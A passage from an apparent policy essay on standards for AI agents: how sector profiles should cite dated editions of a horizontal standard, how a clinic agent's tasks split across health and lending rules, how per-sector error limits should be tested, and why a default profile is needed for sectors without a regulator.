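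A sector profile would do better to cite a dated edition of the horizontal standard and set a deadline for responding to new ones. For example, the sector committee would have six months to adopt a new edition or publish its reasons for waiting. Without a deadline, the sector can fall years behind. If the profile instead refers to "the current edition", a change made for all sectors can alter the rules for hospitals before anyone in medicine has looked at it. Keeping the sector's limits in a separate annex would also let the committee change a number without reopening the whole text.

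### Tasks that cross sectors

The clinic's agent from the earlier example, which books an operation and arranges a loan to pay for it, would fall under two profiles. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of what its agent does, which data it moves, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. For the clinic, the inventory might begin like this:

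| Action | Data | Person affected | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the medical record | Diagnosis, medication | The patient | Health |
| Reserve the operating theatre | Type of operation, date | This patient and others waiting | Health |
| Run a credit check | Name, address, debts | The patient, as a borrower | Lending |
| Draft the loan agreement | Price, result of the credit check | The patient, as a borrower | Lending |

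The diagnosis appears in neither lending row, so the clinic can have its software keep the diagnosis out of both steps. When two profiles cover the same action, the stricter one should apply. That rule fails when the profiles' requirements conflict, for instance if one requires the clinic to keep a document and the other requires the clinic to delete it. The two authorities would have to settle such a case together.

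Each action also needs an error limit suited to its sector. If the medical steps may fail once in 100,000 tasks and the lending steps once in 1,000, lending failures would account for almost all of the combined error rate. Medical failures could increase tenfold and hardly change it. Testers should run the whole task but count medical and lending failures separately.

Connecting a new tool can move an agent into the AI Act's high-risk category, so any new tool should trigger a review of the inventory. An agent shouldn't be able to add tools by itself.

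### Uses with no sector body

No authority would write a profile for the software company, or for most offices and shops. Without one, the parts of the horizontal standard that a profile is meant to fill in would stay blank, so the company would have test methods but no pass marks. The committee behind the horizontal standard should therefore also write a default profile.

NIST's cross-sector Generative AI Profile is one possible starting point, but it dates from July 2024 and covers generative AI in general. The OCC's criteria would be a better basis for agents and would also work outside banking. The default could set a loose limit for actions that anyone can reverse, a tighter one for payments, and the tightest for anything that could injure someone.

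Vendors might prefer the default if it were easier to meet than a sector's profile, and the vendor in the example already declares only "office and technical work". The default should therefore apply only to actions that no sector profile covers. An agent that prepares a drug order would then have to meet the health profile's limit, even if its vendor sold it as office software.
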